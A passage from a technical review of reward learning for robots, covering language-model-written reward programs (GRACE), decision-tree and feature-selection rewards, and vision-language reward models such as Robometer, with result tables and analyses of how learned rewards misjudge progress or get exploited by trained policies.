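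They also prove a limit on how far the matching can distort the reward, but it offers little reassurance. The proof assumes that the learned reward barely differs between objects that are similar under the inferred intent. If clay and paintbrushes count as fully similar, the reward must already treat them alike, so the robot would not need GIFT. The limit also compares the new score with the old reward's score for the same trajectory, not with what the person wants.

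A mistake in the matching appears in the list of matches, not in the weights, which never change. The list is easy to read, so anyone who sees "toothbrush: paintbrush" in it will notice the problem and can correct it before the robot moves. The same error would be much harder to find inside a network that had learned its own measure of similarity.

### Writing the reward as a program

GRACE, a method from researchers at Apple, gives the language model the most control. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, search for a Python program that takes a state and returns a reward. Gradient descent can't adjust a program as it adjusts a network's parameters, so they use an evolutionary search:

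1. A language model reads some of the demonstrations and writes a first set of programs.
2. Each program gets a fitness score, based on the classifier from adversarial IRL. The score is high if states from the demonstrations receive high rewards and other states receive low ones.
3. The search picks a program, favouring fitter ones, and shows the language model its code, some states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them. The language model writes a corrected version.
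4. The fittest programs survive, and the search repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to 100 generations.
5. If necessary, a robot trains on the best program for a while. Its behaviour joins the states that should receive low rewards, and the search resumes.

The last step resembles guided cost learning, where the robot's attempts exposed errors in the cost function. Sapora and colleagues needed this step only for simulated walking robots.

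Most of their tests used BabyAI, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded after training on each reward. GRACE had 8 expert demonstrations per task, and GAIL, the adversarial imitation method, had 2,000.

| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
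| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open a door in a given place | 39% | 100% | 40% |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| Many tasks with one reward | 95% | 92% | 31% |

GRACE sometimes beat the true reward, which rewards only success, because its generated programs also reward progress. The comparison with GAIL is less informative than it looks because GAIL's network received pictures of the grid, whereas the programs read a table listing the type and colour of the object in each cell. When both methods received the same numbers, on four simulated walking robots, the results were closer. On the four-legged Ant, GRACE scored 5,707 and GAIL with 200 demonstrations scored 5,521. On the Humanoid, GRACE scored 5,809 and GAIL scored 6,521. Each GRACE search on these robots took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

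The researchers invented three BabyAI tasks, including the matching door, in case the language model had seen solutions to the public ones. GRACE didn't beat the true reward on any of them. Of the three, an agent could learn only the matching door well from the true reward, and GRACE did less than half as well on it. Yet the programs separated expert states from others with perfect accuracy on every BabyAI task. As in Tien and colleagues' study, high accuracy on held-out data did not guarantee good behaviour.

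Demonstrations can expose a language model's misunderstanding of the task only if the wrong program misjudges some recorded state. On the two-door task, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the doors should open. On a sorting task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. An example of the doors opening in the wrong order would fix the first mistake, but someone has to provide it or a trained agent has to happen to produce it. Methods that write rewards from a task description have no demonstrations to check against. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts*, name confident false statements by language models as a major weakness of this approach. In their system, a second model analyzes videos of the trained robot and suggests changes to the code. The system succeeded 94% of the time on four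 simulated manipulation tasks.

Code also handles images poorly. Sapora and colleagues give the example of a robot that must go to a cat. A network can easily recognise a cat, but defining one in a few lines of Python is nearly impossible. They add that a small change in the environment can break a program completely, whereas a network often gets worse gradually. They also say it is unclear whether GRACE could use millions of demonstrations. They propose letting the program call an object detector, or using a small trainable network for the part that is hard to write. The second idea resembles feature traces, which also put one learned quantity inside an otherwise readable reward.

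### Decision trees and short formulas

Researchers looked for readable alternatives to weighted sums before language models could write code. A decision tree sorts states through a series of yes-or-no questions and assigns a fixed reward to each final branch, or leaf. It can represent interactions and thresholds that a weighted sum can't. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) describes a simulated pilot who chases another jet and loses 100 points whenever the aircraft drops below a safe altitude. A tree can capture that rule with one question about altitude. It is less suited to the pilot's goal of staying 20 units behind the other jet, because it needs many questions to approximate a reward that changes steadily with distance.

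Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, learned reward trees from about 600 pairwise preferences, which take a person roughly an hour to give. Their method estimates a score for each trajectory from the preferences, then sets each leaf's reward to the average score of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by how long each one stays. With simulated preferences, the learned rewards worked as well as the hand-written ones on two of four tasks and slightly worse on the other two. With preferences from 62 people, the method failed on two of the four tasks.

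In one failure, a simulated car was supposed to drive to a goal, and the researchers could find the cause by reading the tree. Two of the tree's questions penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor straight ahead of its starting point. The car always started facing right, and most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight to a goal in front of it. The method spreads credit over the whole trajectory, so it gave the corridor credit for successes that were unrelated to it.

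Later, *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) found reward trees with about 20 leaves "broadly competitive" with neural networks on three aircraft tasks. Engineers had designed 30 features for this work, and simulated pilots gave preferences based on rewards built from some of those features. The results therefore show that a tree can choose well among good features, but they don't show whether it would work without them.

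Kalra and Brown (2023) removed the hand-designed features in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* Their trees send each input down every branch with some probability, so gradient descent can train them directly on images. After training, the reward can come from the most likely leaf, whose path a person can trace, or from an average over all the leaves, which is harder to follow. The table compares both with a neural reward, using the better of two training variants for each video game. Higher values are better.

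| Task | Tree, most likely leaf | Tree, average of leaves | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (at most 200) | 200 | 191 | 156 |
| Grid of digits 0–3 (% of best possible) | 95 | 98 | 99.5 |
| Grid of digits 0–9 (% of best possible) | 93 | 97 | 98 |
| Breakout | 17 | 29 | 49 |
| Beam Rider | 64 | 95 | 255 |

Using a readable tree reduced performance slightly on simple tasks and a lot on the two video games. The ten-digit grid also needed a deeper tree, which Kalra and Brown found hard to interpret.

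One advantage of the readable version is that an engineer can find faults in it before training any agent, as CartPole shows. The task is to balance a pole on a cart without leaving a short track. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the end of the track, so the preferences contained almost no information about the cart's position. The learned tree has three questions, and a plot of each one shows that they depend mostly on the pole's angle. Agents trained on the tree balanced the pole perfectly from the usual starting point but scored about 8 out of 200 when they started near the edge of the track. The neural reward had the same fault, and agents trained on it scored 21 from near the edge, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. An engineer could have found the tree's fault from the plots, provided they thought to ask about the track.

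A computer can also search for features and leave the reward as a weighted sum of them. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) starts with products of up to three state variables. A robot with 17 variables has 1,139 such products. The method estimates how probable each expert trajectory is and keeps the 10 to 20 products that best predict this probability. Maximum entropy IRL then finds their weights.

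| Robot | Selected features | Hand-picked features | Adversarial IRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,514 | 4,991 | 5,264 | 6,806 |
| Walker | 3,108 | 1,233 | 1,856 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 2,110 | 975 | 1,289 | 2,901 |
| Ant | 2,236 | 1,095 | −1,189 | 1,970 |

The selected features beat a 609-parameter network on every simulated robot, which suggests that a readable reward need not perform worse. But scores for neural baselines vary widely between studies. Adversarial IRL scored −1,189 on Ant in this study and 4,308 in GRACE's tests, which used a different simulator. This study's demonstrations all came from simulated experts, and the method has not been tried on images or real robots.

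Even a short formula can be hard to interpret. The HalfCheetah formula has 12 terms, six of which contain forward speed. Five of those six multiply speed by other variables, so the value of going faster depends on the robot's posture and movement. Another term multiplies one variable by the square of a second, which has no obvious meaning. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled the weight on speed, the average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved it, the average fell to 0.09. Both changes were in the expected direction but smaller than the variation in speed within each setting.

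### Checking a program and checking a list of weights

A generated program is often much longer than a list of weights, but a person can read its logic directly. One of GRACE's early BabyAI programs gave the full reward whenever the target object was missing from the grid, on the assumption that the agent had picked it up. Michaud and colleagues had found nearly the same fault in a neural reward, and needed saliency maps and specially made images to confirm it. In GRACE's program, the fault is a single line with a comment that explains the assumption. A later version does not have this fault.

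Comments can also mislead. A comment in GRACE's program for the Hopper robot calls one line a bonus for negative values of the first state variable, but the line lowers the reward when that variable is negative. All the lines that use the variable add up to −2.5 when its value is −1 and −2 when it is +1, so the reward is higher for the positive value, contrary to the program's comments. The program is a weighted sum with separate weights for positive and negative values, so a table of slopes would have made this obvious. The Hopper still scored almost as well with GRACE as with the true reward, so its performance gave no reason to suspect a mistake.

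Other faults appear only when someone tries an unusual input. GRACE's reward for setting a timer on an Android phone is about 220 lines long, most of which extract times from the instruction and the screen. The program recognises "5 minutes" but not "five minutes". If the instruction contains no digits, the program defaults to 60 seconds and rewards the agent for setting a timer of that length. An engineer can find this bug by running one function on a few sentences, without training an agent. Being able to test one part separately is an advantage over a network, whose parts rarely have a meaning of their own.

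The comparison also makes lists of weights look simpler than they are. The highway planner's ten weights are readable because other code computes the distance to the lane centre and to the nearest obstacle, and that code can contain bugs too. A generated program contains both the code that measures the scene and the judgement about what matters. If engineers wrote and tested the measuring functions and the language model only combined them, there would be much less new code to check.

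## Robot reward models trained on large collections of video

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can recognise things that are hard to define in code, such as a half-folded towel, so researchers have turned them into reward models. An engineer gives the model a video of a robot and an instruction such as "put the marker in the cup", and the model scores how well the robot is doing. Finn and colleagues trained a small network for each task from a few dozen demonstrations, whereas a vision-language reward model is a single network with billions of parameters that has to serve every task without designed features or demonstrations of the new task.

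Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, survey 114 such methods. About a quarter estimate how far a task has advanced. Three other groups make up between a fifth and a quarter each: methods that judge which of two behaviours is better, methods that estimate the time or reward still to come, and hybrids that give several kinds of output. Only about a tenth just judge success or failure.

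### How Robometer learns from failed attempts

Robometer, the reward model from the drawer experiments described earlier, is a hybrid released in March 2026. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built it from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. They trained that model further on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, from people and from simulators, including many failed attempts.

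For a successful demonstration, a frame's progress label is the share of the video that has passed. If a video has eight frames, the second gets 0.25 and the last gets 1. Another output predicts whether the task is complete, and its label is 1 only at the end.

Failed attempts can't be labelled this way. If a robot carries a marker most of the way to a cup and drops it, time moves forward while the task moves backwards. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore added a third output, which compares two videos and predicts which one better satisfies the instruction. The training loss is the sum of the errors on the three outputs:

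$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}} + L_{\text{preference}}$$

A computer builds the pairs for the comparisons without asking anyone for new judgements:

- A successful attempt and a failed one at the same task, or two attempts with different recorded progress.
- Two videos of different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction. The other gets a progress label of zero throughout.
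- A successful video and a copy in which part of the action plays backwards, with falling progress labels.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference depends on the difference between two rewards, so every comparison adjusts the reward directly. Robometer instead has separate outputs for preference and progress, so a failed attempt without progress labels can change the progress score only through the layers the two outputs share.

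This indirect method works surprisingly well. The table shows results on videos from new scenes. Kendall's tau measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. If there are no ties, a value of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. The last column gives the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos.

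| Training | Kendall's tau | Success score minus failure score | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Smaller network without the pretrained model | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Training on progress labels alone does little to make the network distinguish doing a task from the passing of time. Adding mismatched instructions and reversed videos corrects much of this, and adding real failures helps further. The correlation with time hardly changes across the first three rows, so an engineer who checked only that number would miss the improvement.

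In a smaller simulated experiment, adding 1,929 failed attempts to 1,709 successful ones raised tau from 0.74 to 0.92. That also more than doubled the amount of data, which may account for some of the gain.

Tian and colleagues, who argued that robot data sets contain too few failures, tested an easier remedy, which was to add examples of failure to the prompt of a reward model based on GPT-5. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved ranking on simple tasks by about 8%, and adding frame-by-frame scores for those videos improved ranking on pouring and tool use by about 10%. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the experiment doesn't show whether examples of failure at one task help the model judge another.

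### Results on new robots and in policy training

The new scenes in the table come from 976 videos recorded at three institutions. Three of the six kinds of body they show, counting human hands as one, were absent from Robometer's training data. Robometer's tau was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward-4B, the best earlier model, and 0.45 for Robo-Dopamine, which ran without the goal image it normally receives. Two methods that prompt a general vision-language model without further training scored below 0.2. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, so roughly a third of its lead over RoboReward-4B comes from the training method and the rest from the larger data set.

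They also used the scores to improve policies on real robots. On a single-stage task, at most 45 minutes of reinforcement learning with Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 85% and 55% represent 17 and 11 successes. The improvement over the starting policy is convincing, but Robometer's lead over RoboReward on the single-stage task could partly be luck.

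Robometer's scores also helped policies learn from existing recordings. On a robot arm absent from Robometer's training set, policies trained with its scores on a mix of good and poor recordings succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative reward.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller benefit when they trained a policy on simulated tasks that their own reward models had not seen. Training with Robometer raised the policy's success rate from 55.6% to 57.4%, while training with RoboReward lowered it to 53.4%. These results are compatible with the real-robot results, because the starting policy was already fairly good and the training method was different. They suggest that the size of the gain depends heavily on the setting.

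### Three separate rewards

Wu and colleagues built their Large Reward Models, also released in March 2026, by training three copies of an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model. The first compares two moments and returns +1 or −1, depending on whether the later one is closer to the goal. The second estimates progress in steps of a tenth, and the third judges whether the task is complete. The labels for all three come from the order of frames in demonstrations, without the paired failures that Robometer uses.

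| Reward used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Ranking | 56.6% |
| Progress | 58.9% |
| Completion | 57.0% |
| Sum of the three | 55.3% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Each row describes one trained policy, and repeated tests of the same policy varied by one to three percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. Wu and colleagues also used the progress reward on real robots, to choose which recorded attempts a policy should imitate. The success rate rose on all four tasks, for example from 38% to 57% for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl. When they chose attempts using scores from the original vision-language model, the success rate fell on two of the four tasks.

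Adding the three rewards together did worse than using any of them alone, possibly in part because their scales differ. If progress slips from 0.4 to 0.3, the progress output falls by 0.1, but the ranking output changes from +1 to −1, so ranking dominates the sum. Wu and colleagues added the outputs without learned weights, which might have balanced them, as they do for designed features.

Splitting the reward into ranking, progress and completion makes it slightly more readable. A person can understand each output, and an engineer can look for contradictions, such as a task marked "complete" at 40% progress. But all three outputs measure the same thing, whereas named features such as "distance to the laptop" and "tilt of the cup" describe different things that someone may care about. The outputs don't show whether the score fell because the robot spilled something or because its arm blocked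 the camera, and an engineer who wants gentler handling has no corresponding weight to increase.

The ranking model writes a short physical comparison before its verdict. This takes about seven seconds, while a progress score takes about a third of a second. An engineer can read the comparison but would still have to test whether the verdict depends on it.

### False progress

To find out what these scores respond to, Liang, Lin and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of real robots with what the robot had achieved at each moment. They then tested 27 evaluators, including Robometer, Large Reward Models and general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

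The scores were fairly good at comparing whole attempts. The top tenth of attempts by Robometer's ranking contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth. The scores were much less reliable from moment to moment. When the task moved backwards from one second to the next, Robometer's score fell only 26% of the time, and 82% of all the falls in its score were false alarms. The progress version of Large Reward Models left its score unchanged about three quarters of the time when the task had moved forwards or backwards. The ranking version detected 75% of the setbacks, but mostly because it predicted setbacks nearly everywhere. Its test used neighbouring video frames, which can look almost identical.

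When the state of the task and the elapsed time implied different scores, the evaluators' scores usually tracked elapsed time. A control that ignored the video and reported only elapsed time got a perfect 1.000 on the field's usual measure, the correlation between score and time in successful videos. In one recording, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over. Scores from five of the nine evaluators plotted for that recording dropped, but scores from two ended higher than before the accident.

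Putting an object in the wrong place was the hardest mistake to detect, since it looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. Robometer was among the best specialised models at detecting it, but no specialised model caught more than half of these mistakes. No evaluator could report that the camera did not show enough to judge, and many reported progress even when the view contained no evidence about the task.

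A policy can learn to exploit errors in its reward model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used an untuned vision-language model to detect whether a simulated robot had assembled a nut. The model often classified the task as complete as soon as the robot picked up the nut. The policy learned to collect a high predicted reward but never completed the task.

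The remedy was to rewrite the instruction. A second vision-language model proposes new wording based on the reward model's mistakes on three to ten demonstrations, and the method keeps the wording if it reduces those errors. False successes count 100 times as much as missed ones. The reward model's parameters stay the same, so the correction is entirely text that a person can read. The method improved policy learning in simulation and also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot.

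### Checking what a score depends on

A saliency map of a video model can show that the score depends on pixels near a drawer, but not whether it depends on the word "middle". Changing the instruction tests this more directly. Luo and colleagues used recordings of a robot opening either the middle or the upper drawer, and changed the instruction to name the upper drawer instead of the middle one. Robometer still gave higher scores to recordings in which the middle drawer opened. Its score depended on whether the robot opened a drawer, but did not correctly reflect whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

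Robometer's published training recipe ends an attempt once the predicted chance of success exceeds 60%. In recordings of drawer-opening attempts, 89% of failures where the robot opened the wrong drawer passed that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes. Three policies trained with the recipe all learned to open the wrong drawer more often, and so did three trained with RoboReward.

In the stacking task, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever of two similar red cubes started in a particular position. When the correct cube started there, training eliminated stacks made with the wrong cube and raised success to 88%. The policy learned to stack the wrong cube when the two were swapped, as described earlier. An engineer who tested only the first arrangement would have concluded that the reward worked well.

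Robometer's training data may explain the drawer error. Its mismatched pairs usually show different tasks, and a network can distinguish opening a drawer from folding a towel without learning to distinguish one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend training on pairs that show the same action on different objects in the same scene. This would probably help with drawers, but people would still have to think of each distinction to include, as they do with hand-designed features.

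### Whether pretraining replaces designed features

Pretraining on broad data partly replaces hand-designed features by teaching a network to recognise objects, actions and many of their relations, which engineers used to measure with separate code. The best evidence is that Robometer can rank attempts by unfamiliar robots in unfamiliar scenes without any task-specific features. A network trained on the same million trajectories without the pretrained model had a tau of 0.01, compared with 0.64 for Robometer. That network was also about an eighth of the size and had a different design, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

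Designed features also restrict what an objective can respond to, while pretraining does not. If a reward depends only on how far the middle drawer is open, opening the upper drawer earns nothing. Robometer can probably distinguish the two drawers, but nothing in its form requires its score to depend on which one is opened. Like much smaller reward models, it can therefore test well and still lead to poor policies. Making the model larger doesn't seem to help either, since Liang, Lin and colleagues found that larger versions of the same model scored about the same as smaller ones.

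Engineers have also moved some of their assumptions into the training data. They label videos as if progress grows steadily with time, and they use reversed videos as if undoing a task resembles doing it backwards. The second assumption can fail, for example because a dropped cup doesn't look like a reversed video of a cup being picked up. Applying the same assumptions to thousands of tasks saves a great deal of work, but they are harder to notice than a missing feature, and any error in them affects just as many tasks.

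Whether such errors matter depends on how the score is used. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses Robometer to decide when a robot should call for help. A simple rule hands control to a person if predicted progress drops sharply or stops growing, and the robot then learns from the person's corrections. The policy is not trained to maximise the score, so training does not push it to exploit the score's errors.

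With suitable settings, the rule separated failed attempts from successful ones with at least 96% balanced accuracy on each of four simulated tasks. Settings chosen on some tasks also worked on others, including four on a real robot. This is compatible with Robometer's poor second-to-second results, because the rule uses longer-term trends and only has to flag a failing attempt once. The simulated tasks also came from a benchmark that supplied some of Robometer's training data, so they were probably easier for it than unfamiliar scenes.

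### Where designed rewards remain in use

Designed rewards are still common in simulators, where a program can read every object's exact position. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider programmed rewards most practical in simulators and in workplaces with suitable sensors. They describe these rewards as flexible and interpretable, since the code specifies how to compute progress, but reliable only if the available measurements capture the task. The simulator's own reward was still the best in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

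Outside simulation, the measurements that a hand-written reward needs are often missing or unreliable. Gumbsch and colleagues mention real-robot rewards that detect a successful placement by checking for coloured pixels in part of a camera image. Such a rule is easy to understand, but it can fail if, for instance, the lighting changes. A person also has to write a new rule for each task, which is impractical for a robot that accepts any instruction.

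Rules are more attractive when a particular mistake must not happen. Robometer has no output for safety, and its developers note that it can't directly sense contact forces or an unstable grip. Tian and colleagues discuss temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "the lid must never touch the bowl". A computer can check such a rule exactly if it knows where the lid and bowl are, though writing enough rules for an ordinary kitchen has proved difficult. In *No Free Checker* (2026), Wan, Yue and colleagues cover roughly 150 ways to check robot behaviour, including rules, formal specifications and safety filters, and conclude that all of them have drawbacks.

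Some systems combine learned and hand-designed rewards. CoRe, a method in Liang, Lin and colleagues' survey, keeps a formal reward written as code and adds a correction learned from a vision-language model's preferences. Luo and colleagues' fix for the drawer task keeps the learned score but first applies a designed rule that resets the other objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any of those objects had moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the neighbouring drawers.
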